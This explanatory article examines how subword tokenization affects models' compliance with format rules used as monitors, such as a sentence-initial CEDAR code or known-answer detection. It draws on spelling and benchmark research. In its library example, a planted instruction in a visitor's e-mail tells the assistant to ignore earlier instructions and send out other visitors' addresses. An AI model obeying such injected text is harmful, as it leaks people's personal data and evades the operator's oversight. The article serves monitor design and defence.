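# Tokenization and the reliability of format-based checks on language models

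## Format checks and how a tokenizer cuts up text

A format check is a way of monitoring a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and AI assistants. The operator gives the model a small rule about the form of its answers, and a separate program raises an alarm when an answer breaks the rule. Suppose a library runs an assistant that replies to visitors' e-mails. Its instructions, which visitors never see, require the sentences of every reply to begin with the letters C, E, D, A and R, in that order. A reply might start: "Currently the reading room closes at six. Each Saturday it closes at four." The monitor checks the first letters of the sentences against CEDAR. If a visitor's e-mail contains a hidden instruction to ignore all earlier instructions and send out other visitors' addresses, an assistant that follows it may well drop the letter rule too, and the monitor would then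 report a mismatch.

An assistant that nobody has tampered with will also sometimes miss a letter, and under some rules it will fail nearly every time. Anyone who designs the check or judges its alarms needs to know how often this happens and why. One possible cause is that most models read and write tokens rather than letters. Tokens are chunks of text, usually several characters long, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary.

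*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes one such check, called known-answer detection. The detector tells a model to repeat a secret key once and ignore the text that follows, then adds the incoming document. The key is a random string, seven characters long in the paper's experiments. If the key is missing from the output, the detector concludes that the document contains a planted instruction and that the model followed it.

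A format constraint is an instruction about the form of an answer, such as its length, layout, casing or use of certain letters, that a program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, compiled 25 types of format constraint for a test called IFEval, including a fixed number of paragraphs, a ban on commas, and a given letter appearing a given number of times. A character-level constraint is a format constraint that depends on individual letters or symbols, as the comma ban and the letter count do but the number of paragraphs does not. Some character-level constraints are tricky even for a person working on paper, such as the rule in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) that no two adjacent words may start with consecutive letters of the alphabet.

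The monitor is meant to detect a compromised model, which is one that is following an intruder's instructions or that somebody has altered or replaced. The baseline failure rate is how often an uncompromised model breaks the constraint under the conditions of use. Liu, Jia and colleagues report that known-answer detection with an ordinary model wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean inputs on some tasks. Training a model specifically for detection brought the figure close to zero. The rate therefore depends on the rule, the model and the kind of material, and a figure measured for one combination may be badly wrong for another.

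### Byte-pair encoding on four words

A subword tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The most common method for building one is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a file compression technique. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems at the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce a word outside it. Spelling words letter by letter would have covered every word but made sequences much longer. BPE compromises by making frequent strings single units and splitting rare words into pieces.

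The method starts by splitting every word of a corpus into characters. It counts all adjacent pairs, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit wherever it occurs, and counts again. The paper's toy corpus contains "low" 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. The pair e + s occurs 9 times, 6 in "newest" and 3 in "widest". The pair s + t also occurs 9 times, and w + e occurs 8 times. If ties are broken in reading order, e + s is merged first.

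| Merge | Count | low (5) | lower (2) | newest (6) | widest (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | l o w | l o w e r | n e w e s t | w i d e s t |
| e + s → es | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w es t | w i d es t |
| es + t → est | 9 | l o w | l o w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| l + o → lo | 7 | lo w | lo w e r | n e w est | w i d est |
| lo + w → low | 7 | low | low e r | n e w est | w i d est |

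(The original algorithm also attaches a mark to the end of each word, which would add one more merge after "est". The table leaves it out.)

The list of merges is now fixed. To cut a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and replays the merges in the order it learned them. For example, "lowest", which never occurred in the corpus, goes from l o w e s t to l o w es t, then to l o w est, lo w est, and finally low est.

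If we number the ten letters of the toy corpus 1 to 10 in order of appearance, and the four merged units 11 to 14, the model receives "lowest" as 14, 12. Nothing about the number 14 indicates that its chunk starts with l or has three letters. The tokens that begin with l are 1, 13 and 14, and those that begin with e are 4, 11 and 12. To start a sentence with a particular letter, a model needs to have learned such lists for its whole vocabulary, which is about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4. Models do learn a good deal of spelling from their training text.

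Real vocabularies look just as arbitrary. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, where "the" is token 1169, "than" is 14813 and "thanks" is 27547, although all three words begin with the same two letters. The same tokenizer cuts "Thing" into "T" and "hing", even though its vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing". Pair counts in a corpus determined those cuts, without regard to syllables or initials.

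### How a model picks the next token

A model generates text one token at a time. Its input is the prompt plus the text generated so far, as a single sequence of numbers, from which it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The generation software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that ends the answer. The software can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can pick at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can produce different answers.

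After its C sentence, the library's assistant must begin the next sentence with E. In an invented example, the model gives "Every" a probability of 0.60, "Each" 0.25 and "Even" 0.12, and spreads the remaining 0.03 over tokens that begin with other letters. A random draw then picks a wrong first letter 3% of the time. If the risk is the same for each of the five sentences and independent between them, the whole reply spells CEDAR with probability 0.97 to the fifth power, about 0.86, and about one reply in seven sets off the alarm. Greedy decoding would remove this sampling risk, but it doesn't help when the most probable token is itself wrong.

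Models turn their raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which, as Vieira and colleagues point out, gives every possible string of tokens a probability above zero. Unless the software blocks the tokens that would break a format rule, the model has some chance of breaking it at each step.

### Canonical tokenization, and what "byte-level" means

A tokenizer always cuts the same text in the same way, but the vocabulary usually permits other cuts. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "cat" with a space before it, which could be one token, or a space and "cat", or a space, "c" and "at". The cut the tokenizer produces is called the canonical tokenization. Tokens are canonical if turning them back into text and tokenizing that text again gives the same tokens. For example, GPT-2's tokens 400 and 68 stand for "th" and "e". Joined, they make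 "the", which the tokenizer turns into token 1169, so the pair is not canonical.

Training text goes through the tokenizer, so a model normally sees only canonical tokenizations in training, but it can still write others. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models identical prompts and looked for answers with identical text but different token counts. The open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct translated one English sentence into the same German sentence twice, once in 26 tokens and once in 28, because it built the words "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" from different tokens. Commercial models did this too, though less regularly. Models can also handle unusual tokenizations in their input. When Zheng and colleagues gave the same Qwen model randomly chosen tokenizations across 20 benchmarks,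 it kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average.

The library's monitor compares letters in the finished text, so it would treat the two German answers as identical. A monitor that works on tokens needs the tokens the model actually produced, which can't be determined from the text alone.

Byte-level tokenizers are often confused with byte-level models, which take in and put out single bytes. Computers store text as bytes, with one byte for an unaccented English letter and two to four for most other characters. Byte-level BPE is ordinary BPE that starts its merges from the 256 possible bytes instead of from characters, so that no text falls outside the vocabulary. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) classes OpenAI's models since GPT-2, the Qwen series and Llama 3 as users of such tokenizers. Their tokens still usually span several characters, but a token can also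 end in the middle of one. For example, an OpenAI vocabulary splits the three-byte first letter of a Sanskrit hymn across two tokens. The term "byte-level tokenizer" in a model's documentation therefore does not mean that the model works letter by letter.

### Why an output breaks a format

In the library example, the third sentence of a reply begins with T, but the rule requires D. This might happen for four reasons.

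The model may be unable to follow the rule. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on format constraints introduced during a conversation, one of which requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with A to Z in order. Twelve models, three from Anthropic's Claude family and nine that are free to download, failed all 369 attempts between them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31 attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 of 31, so the task is possible. A library that had chosen the alphabet over CEDAR would get an alarm on almost every reply. Tokenization may not be the cause, since the rule also requires a long story with an exact number of sentences.

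How a check scores answers also matters. In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer questions in sentences whose first letters spelled a given string, a rule very close to the library's. Their detector gives credit for partial matches. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, it recognised 24.5% of the answers from the small model Qwen3-14B, 98.3% of those from GPT-5.4 and all of those from Gemini 3 Pro. The library's monitor requires all five letters, so it would reject some answers that this detector accepts.

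A model can also follow a rule for most of an answer and then lapse. Xu and colleagues describe a case in which the last word of each sentence had to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 got two of the three links right and followed a second rule about quotation marks, but it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the program rejected the answer.

Third, the model may have put another instruction first. If a visitor asks for a one-word answer, or for opening hours in a table, the reply cannot also be five sentences spelling CEDAR. When designing their test, Zhou and colleagues had to remove prompts with conflicting instructions, such as a request for five paragraphs with a limit of 20 words. In live use nobody removes these conflicts, so even an intact model has to disregard one of the instructions.

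Finally, the model may be compromised. The assistant may have followed an instruction planted in the visitor's e-mail, or somebody may have replaced the model with one that never received the letter rule.

Tokenization can contribute to a model's inability to follow a format and can make lapses more frequent, but it has no bearing on cases where a visitor wants a table. A failed check also doesn't always mean that the model broke the rule, because the checking program can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an e-mail that had to end with a set phrase. The model wrote the phrase in bold, and a plain string comparison failed because of the asterisks.

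The monitor has only the reply and the five expected letters, so it cannot tell which of the four causes put a T in third place. How suspicious the T is depends on how often the three innocent causes produce one.

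## How to tell whether tokenization caused a failure

Tokenization is an obvious possible cause when the library's assistant starts its third sentence with T instead of D. But the same model may spell "The" and "During" correctly when asked, so whether tokenization caused the failure depends on how much spelling the model has learned and whether it can use that knowledge while writing a reply.

### How spelling gets into a model that reads tokens

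A model first replaces each token's number with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of values learned in training. Each layer of the model then revises the embedding using information from the surrounding text. The usual design never gives the model a token's letters, although *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) adds them to the embedding. Researchers look for spelling information inside a model with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict something about a token from the model's internal values, such as whether the token contains an "e". If the probe does better than guessing on tokens absent from its training data, the internal values contain that information, though the model may not use it.

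In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained small models on altered text to find out where this information comes from. Their probe had to decide whether a token contains a given letter, where guessing would score 50%. After ordinary training on web text, it scored 66.7%. They then replaced every letter of the training text at random, which destroys all the words, and the probe still scored 58.2%. With a tokenizer that treats each whole word as one token, it fell to exactly 50%. The difference comes from the order of the BPE merges. Pairs of letters that merge early usually end up inside one token, while pairs that merge late are often split between neighboring tokens. The order in which tokens tend to appear therefore carries some information about their letters.

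Real language adds more clues. Words with related meanings sometimes share letters (slip, slide, slope), endings such as "-ed" go with a grammatical role, and English spelling limits which letters can follow each other within a word. Sato and Sasano isolated this last clue by cutting text mechanically into three-letter pieces. The probe scored 80.3% for pieces inside a word but only 50.1% for pieces at the start of one, where no earlier piece narrows down the letters. With BPE, it scored 75.3% for short tokens at the start of a word. These models were tiny, but the same kind of probe scored 84.0% on GPT-J, a larger public model. Web text also contains dictionaries and word lists, and Sato and Sasano could not fully separate out their contribution.

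The library's rule depends entirely on tokens at the start of a word, and larger models mostly overcome this shortage of clues. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested four models with about seven billion parameters each (parameters are the values that training adjusts). They showed each model three worked examples, such as "hello" followed by its letters separated by spaces, then gave it a single word-initial token of at least five letters to spell. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens without a mistake, while Amber, whose vocabulary is a quarter of the size, spelled 58.86%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, and accuracy fell with each later position.

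The embedding holds only part of this knowledge. Hiraoka and Inui's probes on the embedding identified the first letter with over 80% accuracy in three of the four models, but they did worse with each later letter, and with Amber they did badly even on the first. In later layers, the probes' accuracy jumps sharply, a little before the middle of the stack in LLaMA3-8B. In three of the four models, the jump comes at the layer that draws most heavily on the token being spelled. Near the top, the probes identify letters at every position almost perfectly. When Hiraoka and Inui switched off the 100 most influential neurons for each letter position in LLaMA3-8B, accuracy dropped modestly for the first two letters and much more from the third onwards. They conclude that models learn spelling out as a separate task, and that success at it does not carry over to unfamiliar tasks such as inserting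 letters or spelling backwards. A format check on first letters would therefore probably be more reliable than one on the fourth letter of each sentence, even with the same tokenizer.

A model can also hold the right information and still give the wrong answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models of 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct count was always 1, 2 or 3, and the model had to give it as the next token. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. But a probe on the word's last token recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, and often did so even when the model went on to answer wrongly. Datta and colleagues trace the loss to the last layers, which shift probability towards a stock answer. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, almost always answers 1, and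 its final layer raises the probability of that answer by about 30% on average. So a wrong count does not show that the model lacks the spelling. Similar errors can occur in tasks that don't involve letters. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) attributes errors in counting repeated tokens to a failure in routing information through the network.

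### The dispute over letter errors

Tokenization may explain why a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry". A person can see all three, but the model receives the word as a few numbers. Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, count Shin and Kaneko among the researchers who treat tokenization as crucial to such errors, and Xu and Ma among those who find it insignificant.

Boman (2026) argues in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that tokenization cannot make letter counting impossible. Each token contains a fixed number of r's, and the number of r's in a text is the sum over its tokens. A model that had learned a table with one entry per token could therefore count exactly. A table of initials would do the same for the library's rule. Tokenization therefore loses no information, but the model has to learn the table. Experiments are needed to find out how well a particular model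 has learned it and whether the model uses it at the right moment.

Uzan and Pinter built a test for this purpose from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, to count a letter in a string or give the position of its first or last occurrence, answering with only a number. The models averaged 77.3% on counting, 43.6% on finding the first occurrence and 32.4% on finding the last. Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with properties of the string and its tokens. The table shows these correlations averaged over the seven models. A negative value means that accuracy falls as the property grows, and 0 means no linear relation.

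| Property | Counting a letter | Finding its first occurrence | Finding its last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer (count or position) | −0.307 | −0.306 | 0.071 |
| Length of the string | −0.209 | −0.185 | −0.185 |
| Number of tokens | −0.048 | 0.000 | −0.039 |
| Length of the token holding the letter | not applicable | −0.230 | −0.148 |

When models count letters, the number of occurrences matters far more than the number of tokens. When they locate a letter, accuracy falls as the token containing it gets longer. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, token length had the strongest correlation of all the properties measured, at about −0.25 for both positions. But even the strongest correlation in the table accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in correctness.

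Tokenization may still play a part in counting errors. All seven models read subword tokens, so the study only compares strings cut into few pieces with strings cut into many. If letters were equally hard to read from the tokens in both cases, the correlation would be close to zero even if tokenization had caused every error. Two effects may also cancel out. A string cut into more pieces has shorter tokens, whose letters were easier to read in Sato and Sasano's probe, but the model then has more counts to add up. The evidence on token count is also mixed, since Boman cites a study by Fu and colleagues in which errors correlated with the number of tokens, as well as with string length and repeated letters.

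A more direct test keeps the text the same and changes only how it is split into tokens. Zheng and colleagues tried this on letter tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Splitting the prompt into single characters raised the model's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. It also raised accuracy from 49.7% to 57.4% on an acronym task close to the library's rule, in which the model had to write a list of words whose first letters spelled a random five-letter string. The change removed about a fifth of the counting failures and 15% of the acronym failures, so most failures remained. These shares may understate the effect of tokenization, because the model also had to handle an unfamiliar kind of input.

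One can also train models that differ only in their tokenizers. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 of them, with about a billion parameters each, and gave them simple multiple-choice questions in five languages. Native speakers had altered the questions with typing errors, missing accents, unusual symbols and the like. The models lost between 17% and 27% of their accuracy on average, depending on the tokenizer. The model that reads single bytes lost 22%, the same as several subword models, although it did best on English spelling and grammar mistakes, where it lost only 4%. Size made little difference: with one tokenizer held fixed, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%. This is good evidence that the choice of tokenizer affects how well a model reads damaged text. But no model in the study had to write anything, let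 alone follow a letter rule. Nor was the tokenizer the only thing that varied in practice. Each model trained on the same number of tokens, which came to roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-reading model and 471 for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. (A check on four models trained on equal amounts of text suggests that this does not explain the differences in robustness.)

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, warn about a common way of comparing such models. Bits per byte measures how many bits a model needs to encode a text, divided by the text's length in bytes, and many researchers regard it as independent of the tokenizer. Consider an untrained model that gives every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability. Its score is

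bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ V.

A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, but the two changes do not cancel out. On English web text the score is best at about 24,000 tokens, so some tokenizers score better than others before the model has learned anything. Among trained models with 85 different tokenizers, bits per byte also correlated only weakly with performance on four benchmarks (between +0.02 and −0.30). A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow a letter rule. Schaeffer and Koyejo add that conflicting results about tokenization often come from researchers asking different questions. The same applies to work on letter errors, where CharBench compares different words under one tokenizer, while Zheng and colleagues compare different ways of splitting the same words.

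### Why good reading does not guarantee good writing

Models differ in how well they handle input that has been cut up in unusual ways. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, a Qwen model kept 93.4% of its normal performance when the input was cut randomly and 90.8% when it came one character at a time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%. All three had been through instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to answer requests. Models without it produced garbled text when given such input.

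Most of the 20 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or arithmetic, for which a model needs the meaning of a text rather than its exact letters. One exception is CUTE, a set of spelling and letter-manipulation tasks. Character-by-character input lowered Llama's CUTE score by 15.3 points from 68.0, and Qwen's by 8.8 from 70.0. It improved results on counting and acronyms, which suggests that letter tasks do not all respond in the same way.

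Part of the explanation is that the models apparently join single letters back into words and then work with the words. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into single characters and checked at every layer whether the original whole tokens could be recovered from the internal values. At the best layer, between 51.1% and 96.8% of the tokens could be, depending on the model and the benchmark. Subtracting the component that represented the recovered word sharply reduced accuracy when done from the early layers onwards, but had little effect when done only in late layers. Blocking the exchange of information between letters of the same word in the first five layers also made fewer words recoverable.

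Recovery scores don't fully explain how much accuracy a model loses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had lower scores than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, yet it lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy on the four benchmarks while Llama lost more than 30. Still, the causal tests support the view that these models process single letters mainly by converting them into a more familiar form.

A language model can understand a word without keeping close track of its letters. Zheng and colleagues showed this with two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model correctly repeated words given in an unusual tokenization 92.0% of the time. But when shown a misspelled word alongside a correctly spelled but unusually tokenized one, it identified the misspelling only 55.8% of the time, where chance is 50%.

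To follow a letter rule, a model must also start its sentences with the right letters, not just read the letters in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that models answer in ordinary tokens however the prompt is tokenized. When the library's assistant begins its third sentence, it chooses among whole chunks such as "The" and "During", and it must pick one with the right initial even if another opening would be more natural. Even in the acronym task, changing the tokenization affected only how the model read the required letters. A library that lists the letters separately in its instructions, as C, E, D, A and R, may already get most of the benefit of that change.

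### Four comparisons

These experiments suggest a way to investigate failures in a particular system. Boman's framework gives the basic measure. Run the same set of items with and without one change, and take the difference:

Δ = error rate without the change − error rate with the change.

A positive Δ means that the change reduces errors, but the part changed may not be their only cause, because the parts of the system interact. The tests need a model known to be intact, and several runs per item if the software picks tokens at random. All four comparisons below are worth making because each leaves some uncertainty that another can reduce.

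The first test is to change the tokenization while keeping the text the same. If the model runs on the operator's own computers, the operator can give it a different sequence of tokens that spells the same prompt. If the model then fails less often, the way it receives the letters matters. If not, the tokenization of the prompt is probably not the problem, but the model may still have trouble choosing output tokens by their first letters. Most commercial services accept only text, so the closest substitute is to put separators between the letters. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) does this with slashes, turning "boy" into "b/o/y", to study how models represent rhymes. But separators also change the text, and Uzan and Pinter object that they add noise, lengthen the input and look unlike the text that the model trained on. An improvement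 with separators is therefore weaker evidence that tokenization caused the failure than an improvement with identical text.

The next comparison holds tokenization fixed and varies the count or length. For a counting rule, a tester can choose words that have the same number of tokens but contain the letter once, twice or three times. For the library, the tester can shorten the code. If errors in different sentences are independent, the sentences' pass rates multiply, as in the earlier CEDAR calculation, and shorter codes should fail less often by a predictable amount. If a long code does much worse than predicted, the model is probably losing track of its position in the code. If a short code does hardly any better than a long one, something is making whole replies fail. Results that match the prediction do not rule out tokenization, since each added sentence also gives the model another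 chance to misjudge an initial.

Letting a model reason in writing before it answers tests whether it has the needed information but fails to use it in time. When the model writes a word out letter by letter, the letters become separate tokens that it can use in later steps. CharBench and Datta and colleagues' experiment did not allow written reasoning, so their error rates may be too high for a model that can reason first. Improvement shows that the model can meet the rule with more room to work, but that room also helps with counting and planning. Boman therefore proposes controls that insert a correct spelling, a slightly corrupted one, or irrelevant text of the same length. If the irrelevant text helps as much as the correct spelling, the spelling did not cause the improvement. If the corrupted spelling leads to matching errors, the model is relying on it. The checking program must score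 only the final reply.

To remove letters from the rule, the library could prescribe the five opening words "Currently", "Each", "During", "All" and "Readers" instead of their initials. If the model breaks this rule as often as the original, the difficulty probably lies in the number of sentences, their order or a conflict with the visitor's request. If it breaks this rule much less often, that is evidence, but not proof, that the letters were part of the problem, because the two tasks also differ in other ways. The model can copy the words from its instructions, which makes the new task easier, but only one word fits each place, which makes it harder.

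This comparison helps avoid mistaking a more general weakness for a problem with letters. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models had to count the items in a list. Every model counted random strings more accurately than the comparison items, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens each. If heavy tokenization were the problem, the random strings should have been the hardest to count. One model, given eleven items of several words each, answered "12" in 85% of cases, a mistake that nothing about spelling would produce.

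### A worked case

Suppose the library's staff want to know why intact replies fail the CEDAR check. They take 200 old e-mails they know are harmless and run them through the assistant under five conditions. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Failed replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The rule as it stands | 36 |
| Same instructions, with the code word supplied as single-letter tokens | 35 |
| A three-letter code, CED | 32 |
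| The assistant first writes out a plan of its five opening words | 28 |
| Five prescribed opening words instead of five letters | 27 |

Supplying the code as single letters makes no real difference, so the assistant is not misreading CEDAR. If the risk of failure built up sentence by sentence, an 18% failure rate over five sentences would mean a risk of about 3.9% per sentence. The three-sentence replies for the shorter code should then fail about 11% of the time, or in 22 of the 200 cases. They fail in 32, so most of the failures must have a cause that does not build up with each sentence.

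Of the word-level rule's 27 failures, 25 come from e-mails that also failed the letter rule. The staff read these e-mails and find that the visitors had asked for a table, a list or a one-word answer, and that the assistant gave it to them and dropped the format. Spelling did not cause the failures in these 25 cases, which leaves 11 of the letter rule's 36 failures that may involve letters.

With a written plan, 8 of those 11 replies pass. When the staff ask the assistant for the first letter of each wrong opening word, it names all 11 correctly. It evidently knows the spelling but doesn't always apply it when a common opening such as "The" would be more natural. Tokenization may well contribute, but the tests cannot separate its effect from the difficulty of starting a sensible third sentence with D. The library could prevent up to 25 failures by telling the assistant what to do when a visitor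 wants a table, and 8 more by adding a planning step.

The reply that raised the original alarm, with a T in third place, answered an ordinary question in full sentences, so it resembles the 11 cases rather than the 25. An accidental error could therefore explain the T. But the staff ran their tests on other e-mails, and a planted instruction in this e-mail could also have produced it.

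## Which format instructions models follow, and how often

The library could replace the CEDAR rule instead of repairing it. For example, it could tell the assistant to repeat a code word in every reply, avoid commas, or write exactly 60 words. Models follow some rules of this kind almost every time and others in fewer than half of their answers, even when the prompt contains no other rule.

### How the standard tests score an answer

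Many published compliance rates come from IFEval or from tests modelled on it. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with up to three format constraints. One example in Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a guide to running the test, asks for a summary of a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words, without commas and with at least three highlighted sections. Suppose a model writes a suitable summary but puts "Sure, here it is:" on a line above it. Under strict scoring, the comma in that line breaks the no-comma rule. Loose scoring also checks the answer without its first line, without its last line, without asterisks, and with every combination of these changes. The answer passes a rule if any of the eight versions, including the original, satisfies it, so this one passes the no-comma rule once its first line is removed.

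The test measures accuracy both per prompt and per instruction. Under strict scoring, the example answer meets two of its three rules, so it scores 0 per prompt and 2/3 per instruction. Under loose scoring, both figures are 1. Inspect Evals averages the four numbers into a final accuracy, here 0.67. The library's monitor checks one rule against the unmodified reply, so strict accuracy per instruction is the closest match.

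By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* therefore introduced a harder test, IFBench, with 58 new constraints on 300 prompts from real conversations. One constraint requires two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%. The paper attributes the low scores to models overfitting to IFEval's 25 constraint types and failing to generalise to new ones.

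Those scores are now out of date. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which helped create IFBench, listed scores of 82.9% for xAI's Grok 4.20, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. In November 2026, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* was 83.3%, for Grok 4.3.

A model's IFBench score is a poor guide to how well it follows other format rules. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on 36 types of rule, with 1 to 12 rules in each prompt. GPT-5.5 came first, meeting every rule in 64.2% of prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 49.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39.4%, although Gemini scored higher than Claude on IFBench. A library choosing between models would learn more from testing its own rule a few hundred times than from either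 ranking.

### Fixed strings, layout and casing

Copying a fixed string requires little tracking. The string's tokens are already in the prompt, so the model only has to reproduce them in order at the right point, wherever the token boundaries fall. In Vasileva's tests, models included required words 98% of the time when that was the only rule. They also had to put every answer between two fixed tags. Twelve of the 15 models did this at least 90% of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did it 73% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 47%. Vasileva attributes low rates to reasoning that leaked into the answer. A model can therefore often fail a check for a fixed string for reasons unrelated to copying.

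A model has to keep track of its position in the document to follow a layout rule. Token boundaries usually help, because line breaks and list markers tend to have their own tokens. Vasileva found 99% compliance for bullet lists and 94% for tables when each was the only rule. But compliance varies by model. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, a 2026 benchmark of instruction compliance, Llama 3 models scored 0.97 to 0.99 on an instruction to write the body of a text as dashed lists, while Qwen3 scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.07. Since a dash is easy to produce, the difference probably comes from the list styles the models learned in training. *LIFT* (2026), which tested newer models, found that the leading ones scored close to the maximum on document structure and number of emojis, and differed most on lists, tables and casing.

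Casing rules apply to the whole answer, so a single capital breaks an instruction to write entirely in lower case. "The" and "the" are normally different tokens, so a model can distinguish them, but it must avoid its usual choice at the start of every sentence and in every name. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model met IFEval's casing rules 93.3% of the time after training aimed at format constraints.

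Written reasoning before the answer helps with some rules but not others. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared five sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning consistently lowered compliance with the all-lowercase and no-comma rules, while compliance with word-count and letter-frequency rules stayed about the same or improved. Planning can help a model reach a total, but it apparently does little to prevent a stray capital letter later in the answer.

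### Banned punctuation and banned letters

To write without commas, a model has to avoid a small group of tokens at every step and build its sentences differently. A comma usually has its own token, which mostly helps, but vocabularies also contain tokens that join a comma to other symbols. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance with several bans on two small models, using 120 answers for each ban.

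| Ban | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Commas | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Colons | 65.8% | 96.7% |
| Semicolons | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| The word "the" | 92.5% | 99.2% |

Llama had trouble avoiding colons because it tends to write headings such as "Step 1:". It avoided commas almost perfectly, even though they are far more common in ordinary prose. A character's frequency is therefore not enough to predict how often a particular model will break a ban on it.

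A banned letter is harder to avoid than a banned word or digits, because it occurs inside thousands of tokens. The model has to identify which tokens contain the letter and find other words that fit the sentence. Token boundaries make this harder, although finding substitutes would be difficult even without them. In Vasileva's tests, models avoided a given letter only 47% of the time when that was the only rule, compared with 98% for a forbidden word and 99% for digits. The tests used the 5th to 15th most common letters in English, so the 47% figure does not include bans on "e", the most common letter.

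Most failing answers came close to passing. Vasileva also gave partial credit, and the average partial score for letter bans was close to 100%. In the failing answers, 70.6% of the violations were in the first fifth of the text.

Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Gatsby without the 'E'*, used small language models to rewrite *The Great Gatsby* without "e", its most common letter. The first prompt only told the models to rewrite the text without using "e", and they often deleted the letter from words (as "behind" would become "bhind") instead of choosing other words. A revised prompt, which prohibited words containing the letter, gave better results. The finished text has no "e", but the software blocked every token containing one, so the result does not show how well the models would have followed the prompt on their own.

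In the same study, banning any one of the 16 least common letters changed the meaning little. The most common of these is "u", which makes up 3.6% of English text. Banning more common letters distorted the meaning more. In the version without "e", which makes up about 12% of English text, the father's advice to remember other people's disadvantages becomes a muddled remark about luck.

The library could reduce both problems by banning a rare letter such as "z", but a compromised assistant would then usually pass the check too, because short replies often contain no "z".

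### Letter counts and lengths

To follow a rule about the number of letters, a model must keep a running total over the whole answer. Token boundaries make this harder too, but a rule with some tolerance is easier to meet than an absolute ban. The models Vasileva tested kept to a prescribed ratio of vowels to consonants 81% of the time when it was the only rule.

Words are easier to count, because in many vocabularies a token that begins a word includes the space before it. The model still has to keep count and finish its last sentence at the right moment. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) compared the lengths of generated texts with the models' estimates and found that the errors grew with the length of the text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct estimated words much better than tokens and followed word limits better than token limits, even though it reads and writes in tokens.

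In *IFHierBench*, Mao and Chen (2026) tested the same seven models on exact word counts and exact character counts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran with a high reasoning setting.

| Model | Exact number of words | Exact number of characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.6% | 77.8% |
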